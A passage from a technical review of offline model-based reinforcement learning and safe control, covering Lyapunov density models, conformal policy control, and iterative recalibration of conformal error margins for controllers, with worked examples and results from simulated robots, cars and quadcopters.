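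NEUBAY commonly simulates 64 to 512 steps at a time. Versions with short rollouts failed because they overestimated values. A rollout of H steps ends with a learned estimate of all later reward, weighted by β^H. With β = 0.99, that weight is 95 per cent after 5 steps but less than 1 per cent after 500. NEUBAY still uses ensemble disagreement to decide where to stop a rollout. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stops rollouts at uncertain transitions, much as MOReL does.

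Pessimism may help partly for reasons unrelated to model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which makes the model error and therefore the penalty zero. Methods that penalize model error then failed completely on most of the tasks, though they should have done better if model exploitation had been their only problem. A likely reason is that values at the ends of short rollouts were overestimated, which a penalty can also reduce.

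*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) criticizes uncertainty penalties computed one transition at a time. Its method instead treats the whole dynamics model as uncertain when computing long-term reward.

### Why checking single steps is not enough

A controller can choose an input that the data covers well in the current state and still reach a state where the data covers none of the available inputs. MOPO and MOReL account for this in principle, because they add up penalties along whole trajectories. A planner that checks only the next few steps can miss it. Even with summed penalties, a policy will leave the data if the model predicts enough reward there to outweigh them.

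Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, give an example in which the planner knows the dynamics and the data distribution exactly. The state is a whole number, each input moves the plant by that amount, and the reward equals the input, so moving right pays. The plant starts at 0, and the planner looks 10 steps ahead. The data have the following distribution:

- Single steps to the right from each position from 0 to 9, and single steps to the left from each position from 0 to −9, have probability 1/22 each.
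- Waiting at −10 also has probability 1/22.
- At position 10, the data contain 1,000 different inputs, each with probability 1/22,000.

Suppose the planner may use only state-input pairs with a probability of at least 1/22. Ten steps to the right satisfy this rule, so the planner moves right. From position 1 onwards, the data contain only steps to the right, and the plant ends up at 10, where every input is rare. A planner that looked 11 steps ahead would have avoided this, but for any planning length, some dataset causes the same failure.

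The safe choice is to move left to −10 and stay there. To find it, the controller must identify the states from which it can indefinitely remain within the states and inputs covered by the data.

### Lyapunov density models

A Lyapunov density model answers this question with a single function G(x,u). Let P(x,u) be the probability density of the training data. For a deterministic plant that moves in discrete steps, G is a continuous function that satisfies two conditions at every state and input:

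1. G(x,u) ≥ −log P(x,u).
2. After applying u in state x, some next input u′ in the next state x′ gives G(x′,u′) ≤ G(x,u).

The engineer chooses a minimum density p_min and allows only inputs with G(x,u) ≤ −log p_min. The second condition ensures that each allowed input leads to a state where at least one input is also allowed, so the controller can stay within the limit indefinitely. The first condition ensures that every state-input pair the controller visits has a density of at least p_min. G keeps the controller to states and inputs that resemble the data in the same way that a control barrier function keeps a system in safe states.

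The least restrictive G comes from finding the lowest density on each possible future trajectory and choosing the trajectory where this minimum is highest. An algorithm can compute G by starting from −log P and repeatedly replacing G(x,u) with the larger of −log P(x,u) and the smallest G(x′,u′) available at the next step. In the example, G is log 22,000 for a step right from 0 and log 22 for a step left, so the controller moves left.

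Which data an engineer collects can matter more than how much of the state space the data cover. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a plant whose state spirals outwards unless a controller intervenes. If the recorded inputs are random and mostly close to zero, the densest data show the plant drifting away, so a new controller can stay in the densest region only very near the centre. If the data come from a noisy stabilizing controller, the new controller can stay within most of the densest region of those data.

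For larger systems, Kang and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate P and another to estimate G, using the same recorded transitions as the dynamics model. They tested the method on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulation of patients' blood glucose. In each test, a planner used a learned dynamics model and was constrained by G, by the data density alone, by ensemble disagreement, or not at all. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded, and the one constrained by G achieved the highest median reward on all three tasks.

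The comparison used only five training runs per task and the best threshold for each method. An engineer without a simulator would have to choose the threshold some other way. Kang and colleagues also report results summed over a range of thresholds, which avoids this choice. The hopper fell over with a loose threshold, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one.

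The learned G can also be wrong, and the planner searches for inputs that look good and have a low estimated G. Kang and colleagues therefore train G to be less likely to give values that are too low for inputs outside the data. They also prove a weaker guarantee that allows for errors in P and G, but it deteriorates quickly with time if the training discounts future densities, as their analysis generally assumes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no other errors, a guaranteed probability of 0.01 falls to about 0.000003 after 100 steps.

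High data density does not guarantee that the dynamics model is accurate. A straight line fitted to curved data, for example, can be wrong even where the data are dense. To use G with a robust barrier condition, an engineer would still need a bound on the model's error in the dense region. G would then help the controller stay where that bound applies.

### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

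*Conformal Policy Control* needs no learned estimate of uncertainty. It starts from a policy π₀ that is already known to be safe enough, and from an optimized policy π₁ that nobody has tested. Both choose their actions at random with known probabilities. The method mixes them by limiting how much more likely an action may become:

π_b(u|x) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(u|x) and b π₀(u|x).

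A very small b reproduces the safe policy, and a very large b reproduces the optimized one. Suppose the safe policy brakes gently 90 per cent of the time and hard 10 per cent, while the optimized policy reverses these figures. The mixture brakes hard 50 per cent of the time at b = 1 and 75 per cent at b = 3. If hard braking breaks a safety rule in one case out of five and gentle braking never does, the failure rate is 10 per cent at b = 1 and 15 per cent at b = 3. A permitted failure rate of 10 per cent therefore allows b = 1 but not b = 3.

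The method chooses b using losses recorded under the safe policy, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. For each b, it weights every recorded loss by how much more or less likely the mixture is than the safe policy to choose the recorded action, as in weighted conformal prediction. It also gives the new case a weight and assumes the worst possible loss for it. It starts with the smallest b and stops raising it before the weighted risk exceeds the permitted level α. It searches in this order because picking the most aggressive policy that looked safe would favour policies whose risk was underestimated by chance.

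The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) s,

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen b changes when one data point is replaced. For α = 0.1, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the limit is 0.145. Four assumptions support it:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most α.
- Every action that one of the policies can take is possible under the others.
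- Some b passes the test. If none does, the method falls back on the safe policy.
- The situations in which the policy acts keep the same distribution.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

The amount of data limits how far the policy can move. If 100 recorded cases have an average weight of 1 and the new case could have a weight of 10, the reserve for the new case is 10/110, or about 0.09. With α = 0.1, that leaves only about 0.009 for the violations in the data.

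In one experiment, a learner chose which measurements to add to its training set from data on robot-arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the permitted 20 per cent while the learner's prediction error fell. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a test problem modelled on protein design. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80 per cent. Control slightly improved on the uncontrolled search when the permitted rate was above 60 per cent, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences, but a limit that loose would be of little use for a physical machine.

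None of these experiments involved a feedback controller, whose actions affect later situations and so break the fourth assumption. An engineer could avoid this by treating a whole run as one decision, for example by drawing the controller's gains at random before each run and then keeping them fixed. The initial state would be the situation and the gains would be the action, so changing how often each gain occurs would not change the distribution of initial states. The guarantee would then apply to the average over runs, not to each initial state.

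### The cost of staying near the data

Even with a perfect error estimate, a policy that stays near old data can improve only as far as those data allow. For each robot, Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on two datasets of equal size, one from an untrained random policy and one from a partly trained policy.

| Robot | Return with random data | Return with data from a partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
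| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

MOPO had a similar limit with the ant. Trained on recordings of the ant running forward, it learned to make the ant run at 45 degrees almost as well as the best recorded run, but failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

A better algorithm can't remove this limit entirely. Kidambi and colleagues prove that for some plants, any method that uses only the recorded data falls short of the best policy if that policy needs states and inputs missing from the data. With β = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the shortfall already reaches about one step's full reward when the best policy spends 0.2 per cent of its discounted time there.

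A penalty can also cause losses that better use of the same data would avoid. Ni and colleagues consider a choice between two options. All the data come from the first, which succeeds half the time, and the networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second. A large enough penalty therefore makes the agent choose the first option every time, even if the second would almost always succeed. Without the penalty, their agent tries the second option after deployment and keeps whichever works better. If the second option is worse, the agent loses a little reward before switching back. On a physical machine, trying the second option would mean applying an input whose effects nobody has measured.

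## Recalibrating after each change of controller

An engineer can run the new controller, measure the model's errors and update the error bound, rather than keep the controller near old data. The new bound changes the controller again, so the engineer has to repeat the process. This works only if the controller and the bound eventually converge and the plant stays safe until they do.

### Performative prediction

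*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on the new data, its rates change, which changes the data again.

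A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes it as a model that those data can't show to be suboptimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with one lowest point) and the data don't change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

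A stable model isn't always a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model, because retraining doesn't account for how a different model would change the data.

For a controller, the margin r takes the place of the model, and the scores of controller π_r take the place of the data. As before, Q(r) is the 1 − α quantile of those scores. A margin is adequate if Q(r) ≤ r, and a stable margin r* satisfies Q(r*) = r*.

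Stability is more useful here than it is for models in general. Suppose changing the margin by one unit changes Q by at most κ, with κ below 1. Then r − Q(r) rises with r, so the stable margin r* is the smallest adequate margin, and every larger one is also adequate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that, for their planner, r* also gives the best objective value of any adequate margin, because a larger margin rules out plans without allowing new ones.

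### Why plain recalibration is one round late

The obvious procedure gives a bound that is valid for the controller just run, but not necessarily for the next one. The engineer runs controller π_j with margin r_j, measures the quantile q_j of its scores, and uses r_{j+1} = q_j as the margin for π_{j+1}.

Two made-up plants show the effect. On the first, a larger margin leads to larger errors, with Q(r) = 1 + 0.5r. On the second, a larger margin leads to smaller errors, with Q(r) = 3 − 0.5r. Both have the stable margin r* = 2. Starting from no margin and measuring every quantile exactly, plain recalibration gives:

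| Round | First plant: margin used | First plant: margin needed | Second plant: margin used | Second plant: margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 2.06 |

Both sequences approach 2, but the margin is too small in every round on the first plant and in every other round on the second. Even a margin that is only slightly too small can lose most of its coverage if the scores are close together.

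Starting from a large margin helps on the first plant, where the margins would then decrease towards 2 and all be adequate. On the second plant, the margins would still alternate.

### Repeating until the bound stops moving

Binny and Dixit accept this delay and ask when the process converges. Their car plans ten steps ahead and keeps a margin from the predicted position of every other car, with a separate margin for each prediction step. In each round they collect new trajectories, compute new conformal margins and give them to the planner.

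To study convergence, Binny and Dixit measure how far apart two distributions of trajectories are with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the trajectories to turn one distribution into the other. They assume two Lipschitz constants:

- If two distributions are a distance d apart, their conformal margins differ by at most L_CP d.
- If two sets of margins differ by m, the distributions they produce are at most L_MPC m apart.

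After one round, two distributions that started a distance d apart are at most L_MPC L_CP d apart. If L_MPC L_CP is below 1, every round brings them closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the process then converges from any starting distribution to the only distribution that a round leaves unchanged.

Binny and Dixit argue that the first constant is at most 1 under mild conditions, but this is hard to justify because a quantile can jump when the distribution barely changes. Suppose 90 per cent of runs have an error of 0.1 and the rest have an error of 1. The 90 per cent quantile is 0.1. If the error of one run in a thousand rises from 0.1 to 1, the distribution of errors shifts by only 0.0009, but the quantile rises by 0.9. To exclude such jumps, one has to assume that enough runs have errors close to the quantile.

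Binny and Dixit tested the method in simulation with cars that start on a circle and must reach roughly opposite points. A neural network predicts the other cars' movements. They compared four controllers: one without a margin, one calibrated once on 1,000 trajectories, one recalibrated over four rounds with 250 trajectories each, and one that also retrained the predictor in each round. In the two-car tests, only the first car used a conformal margin, and up to 15 per cent of prediction errors could exceed it. In the three-car tests, all three cars used margins, and the limit was 10 per cent. A run counts as a success if the car reaches its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

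| Cars | Method | Collisions | Errors above the margin | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated and retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
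| 3 | Recalibrated and retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With three cars, the margin that was calibrated only once failed four times as often as it was supposed to. With two cars, it was far too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. These opposite errors in similar settings fit the earlier point that the size of a shift doesn't determine its direction.

The paper's headline figure, an improvement in success of up to 9.6 per cent, is the relative gain from 88.5 to 97.0 per cent with three cars, using the version that retrains the predictor. With three cars, recalibration alone brought the errors close to the limit but left the success rate about the same, although it did raise success with two cars.

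### What happens before convergence

The guarantee applies only to the distribution at the fixed point. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues criticize an earlier method of steering robots through crowds for this limitation, and Binny and Dixit's method shares it.

The round-by-round results show how much harm the gap can cause. With two cars and no retraining, the margin was too wide in the first round, when only 0.2 per cent of errors exceeded it. The correction in the second round went too far. The share rose to 16.6 per cent, above the limit, and collisions rose from none to 6.5 per cent. With three cars and retraining, 71 per cent of errors exceeded the margin in the first round and 27 per cent in the second, against a limit of 10 per cent. An engineer working with a physical machine would have to run all these rounds on it.

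Binny and Dixit steady the process by mixing each newly measured margin with the old one, giving the new one a weight of 0.8 or 0.9. The mixture is cautious when the margin is falling, because it is larger than the measured bound, but it is smaller than that bound when the margin is rising. Since the process starts from a margin of zero, the first mixed margin is always 20 or 10 per cent below the measured one.

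Convergence is also hard to detect. Binny and Dixit stop when the margins change by less than a threshold, which took four rounds in their test with three cars. When they continued without retraining, the margins began to oscillate, especially with little smoothing. They conclude that the fixed point was unstable. This couldn't happen if the product of the constants were below 1, so the theorem's condition probably doesn't hold here.

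### A budget for the next update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every round. They published a version of their method for planning among pedestrians and other agents in November 2025, and one for barrier and Lyapunov controllers in June 2026. Both versions add a margin to the measured quantile to cover how much the next update could raise the error.

The statistical tool is adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and others introduced in 2022 for data that someone may have tampered with. It also applies when the scores shift because the controller changed. If the change can raise any score by at most M, adding M to the quantile restores the coverage guarantee.

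The argument compares the two controllers from the same initial state. Suppose that, for every initial state x(0),

s(x(0), π_{j+1}) ≤ s(x(0), π_j) + M.

Whenever the old controller's score is at most q_j, the new controller's score is at most q_j + M. If the first event has probability at least 1 − α, so does the second. Fresh runs draw their initial states from the same distribution as before, so the bound also holds for them. M may depend on the calibration data, because the inequality holds for every initial state once the data have determined both controllers.

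This also works when two deterministic controllers never produce the same trajectory, unlike a limit based on the total variation distance between whole trajectories.

The difficulty is that M depends on the next controller, which depends on the next margin, which has to include M. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this with two sensitivity constants:

- L_U is the largest change in the input, at any state, for each unit of change in the margin.
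- K_T is the largest change in the score over T seconds for each unit of change in the input.

Their product κ = K_T L_U limits how much the score can change for each unit of change in the margin. The next margin is then large enough if

r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

The smallest solution depends on whether the measured quantile is below or above the current margin. If q_j ≤ r_j, the margin can shrink, and |r_{j+1} − r_j| is r_j − r_{j+1}. Setting the two sides equal and solving gives

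r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ).

If q_j > r_j, the margin has to grow. The sign inside the absolute value changes, and the solution is

r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ).

The second formula requires κ < 1. Otherwise, each unit added to the margin could raise the error by a unit or more, and the margin would never cover the error. In the scalar barrier example, κ is at least 2, so the method gives no margin, and no constant margin works there.

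Take κ = 0.3, a current margin of 2.75 and a measured quantile of 2.3. The margin can shrink, so the next one is

(2.3 + 0.3 × 2.75)/1.3 ≈ 2.40.

The margin falls by about 0.35. Multiplying that by 0.3 gives a budget of about 0.10, which is the amount added to 2.3. If the measured quantile had been 3.0, the next margin would have been about 3.11.

When the margin is shrinking, this rule is a weighted average like Binny and Dixit's, and κ = 0.25 reproduces their weight of 0.8. When the margin is growing, the budget puts the new margin above the measured quantile, whereas their smoothing puts it below.

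Both made-up plants have κ = 0.5. On the first, the budget rule raises the margin from zero to the stable value of 2 in one round. On the second, it raises the margin to 6 and then lowers it to 2. The rule never sets too small a margin, but for a round it can set one much larger than needed.

A more exact version leaves out L_U and searches for the smallest margin r that satisfies r ≥ q_j + K_T ‖π_r − π_j‖, where ‖π_r − π_j‖ is the largest difference between the two controllers' inputs. Each trial value of r requires solving the control problem again, which can be slow.

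### What the guarantee covers

The theorem has two levels of probability. The calibration runs of round j produce a margin, and with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent, the next controller's score stays within that margin with probability at least 1 − α. If the barrier condition is solvable with that margin and the plant starts in the safe set, the plant then stays in the safe set for T seconds with probability at least 1 − α.

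The extra level of confidence requires the stricter quantile described earlier. At α = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this quantile requires at least 150 runs per round. With 200 runs, it is the third-largest score.

The confidence level applies to each round separately. Over 20 rounds at 95 per cent each, the theorem guarantees only about 36 per cent confidence that every margin was valid. To be 95 per cent confident about all 20, the engineer needs about 99.75 per cent confidence in each, which takes at least 300 runs per round.

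Convergence is a separate result. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show that, apart from sampling error, the distance between the margin and r* is multiplied in each round by at most

2κ/(1 − κ).

This is below 1 if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.3 it is 6/7, so the theorem guarantees only slow convergence. If sampling error shifts each measured quantile by at most C, the margin ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of r*, which is 10C at κ = 0.3.

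Safety in each round doesn't depend on this condition, and convergence doesn't strictly need it. Suppose the engineer could measure every quantile exactly. If the margin starts below r*, the update raises it to r* or above in one round. After that it never drops below r*, and each round multiplies its distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for every κ below 1. The larger factor in the theorem can therefore apply only once, in the round that raises the margin to r* or above. Sampling error complicates this argument, but the argument may explain why the method also settled in experiments with κ above 1/3.

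### The maze

In the first barrier study, a point has to cross a maze of 17 circular obstacles in 12 seconds. In the model, the point moves with exactly the velocity the controller commands. In the simulated plant, each obstacle turns the velocity of a passing point by up to 32 degrees, and the point also drifts slightly. The safe set leaves a buffer around each obstacle equal to a quarter of the obstacle's radius.

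Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues ran 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration and 500 test trajectories. They set κ to 0.3 and aimed for coverage of at least 0.9. With the budget, the margin fell from about 2.75 to 2.38 within roughly two rounds. The final round looked like this:

| | No margin | Calibrated once | Plain recalibration | With budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 2.246 | 2.336 | 2.380 |
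| Coverage | 0 | 0.668 | 0.872 | 0.998 |
| Runs without a collision | 26.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the budget rule reached the target, but none of the three controllers with a margin had a collision. The maze results are therefore evidence about the validity of the error bound, not about safety. The three margins differ by only 6 per cent, and a residual slightly above the margin does no harm unless it pushes the point towards a nearby obstacle.

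Plain recalibration probably fell short because it had not settled after 20 rounds, and the scores were still changing from one controller to the next. Once the margin stops changing, the budget is zero, so both rules should give the same result. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the third-largest of 200 scores covers about 98.5 per cent of new runs on average if the controller stays the same.

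The budget rule's coverage of 0.998 is also well above the target. Most of the excess comes from the strict quantile that a small calibration set requires, so more runs per round would reduce it.

### The pendulum and the quadcopter

The pendulum study repeats a test by Hsu and Tsukamoto with a cruder model. Over ten rounds with κ = 0.8, all three rules gave nearly the same margin: 0.5271 when calibrated once, 0.5272 with plain recalibration and 0.5282 with the budget. Their coverage was between 0.98 and 1. Every run with a margin met the stability bound, compared with 36 per cent of runs without one.

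Calibrating once was enough because the largest error hardly depended on the controller. An engineer could have found this out by running one more round and checking whether the quantile had changed.

In a simulator, the quadcopter has to fly through a corridor between columns. A learned policy steers it towards the goal without seeing the columns, and a barrier controller corrects the commands. The model leaves out damping. Larger margins make the quadcopter stop sharply in front of forbidden areas, which increases the model's error. More caution also led to larger errors on the first made-up plant.

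The initial margin of 2 made the quadcopter try to avoid the corridor altogether. Calibrating once under that controller gave a margin of 0.671, which was still so large that the quadcopter got stuck, though it didn't crash. Repeated updates with κ = 0.6 reduced the margin further, until the quadcopter flew through consistently and kept its distance from the columns.

### Pedestrians and other quadcopters

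Plain recalibration fails most clearly in a planning study by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. A car has to pass a pedestrian who moves away in response when the car comes close, but the predictor assumes that the pedestrian walks straight on. Each round used 1,000 runs.

With plain recalibration, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin stabilized. Margins calibrated only once, at about 0.54, also had coverage near zero. They allowed plans with better objective values, but only because they underestimated the error. With the budget, coverage stayed at the target while the margin fell from its maximum to about 0.78.

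In another test, one quadcopter flew among five others. Its margin started at 8 metres, and the first measured quantile was about 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the rule gives a next margin of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.82 metres. By round 5 the margin was about 1.02 metres, and the quadcopter made much better progress towards its goal.

None of the methods had a collision in this test, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The test calculates a 90 per cent bound for each of the five neighbours and uses the largest. The five failure probabilities could add up to 50 per cent, so this guarantees only 50 per cent coverage for all five neighbours at once, although the observed coverage stayed above 90 per cent.

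### Where the sensitivity constant comes from

The guarantee depends on κ, and calculating κ requires knowledge of the plant that the engineer lacks. K_T comes from Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics f, which bound how much the rate of change can vary with the state (L_x) and with the input (L_u). As with regional bounds, data alone can't prove that these constants are large enough.

Even with the right constants, the formula gives very large values. Two runs from the same state under slightly different controllers drift apart, and the drift changes their inputs, which drives them further apart. If L_π limits how fast a controller's input changes with the state, the gap after T seconds is at most

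(L_u/Λ)(e^(ΛT) − 1) × (largest difference in input), with Λ = L_x + L_u L_π.

This grows quickly in the maze. The basic controller commands a speed of 0.6 times the distance to the goal, which alone makes Λ at least 0.6 per second, so the exponential exceeds 1,300 after 12 seconds. With the maze's residual, the formula gives a κ well over 100.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list κ = 0.3 among the experiment's settings. The true sensitivity may well be that small, because the controller steers all runs towards the same goal, which the formula ignores. In that case, the coverage in the maze supports κ = 0.3 as a good guess but doesn't test the guarantee as the theorem states it. The same applies to the values of 0.8 and 0.6 in the other studies.

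They suggest estimating the constants from data instead, by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest change observed. If the trials are dense enough, the estimate is an upper bound with some stated confidence, and the engineer has to subtract the chance that the bound is wrong from the overall confidence. On a physical plant, this means more runs, with controllers that nobody has certified yet.

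There may also be no small κ. When a car can pass a pedestrian on either side, a slightly larger margin can move the best path from the left to the right. The input then jumps, so L_U is infinite. The planning paper derives L_U for convex problems with a single best solution, but keeping a minimum distance from a pedestrian isn't a convex constraint.

### The first controller and the number of runs

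The planning method assumes that the first controller is already safe. In practice, the engineer would start with a margin so large that it should hold for any permitted controller. This isn't always possible, since a margin that large can leave the controller with no permitted input or, as with the quadcopter, unable to reach its goal.

The barrier method drops this assumption, so its guarantee begins with the second controller. This makes the theorem more general, but someone still has to carry out the first 200 runs with a controller that may be unsafe. The barrier method needs its Lipschitz constants to hold only in a bounded region, but it assumes that no controller under consideration drives the plant out of that region. The planning method needs constants that hold for every state and input.

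All of these studies took place in simulation, where it is easy to collect many runs. The quadcopter study used 10 rounds of 300 seven-second calibration flights, or almost six hours of flight, not counting the test flights. The pedestrian study used 1,000 encounters per round. These studies compute each round's quantile only from that round's runs, whereas DAgger keeps the data from all rounds and uses them to improve the model. In these studies the model usually stays the same, so recalibration measures the model's error under the new controller but does not reduce it.

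### Performative risk control

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same circular dependence in a setting other than control. Its method recalibrates a predictive model whose use changes the data, keeping the risk below a chosen level in every round while the predictions improve. In that respect, it is closer to the budget method than to Binny and Dixit's. The experiments are on credit default.

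Performative risk control allows different measures of risk, whereas the barrier method bounds only the largest residual on a trajectory. But a controller's decisions, unlike a lender's, pass through a feedback loop hundreds of times before anyone measures the outcome, which makes K_T hard to bound. To use the framework on a plant, an engineer would still have to limit how strongly a change of margin affects the errors. Otherwise, they could infer nothing about the next round from the current round's data.
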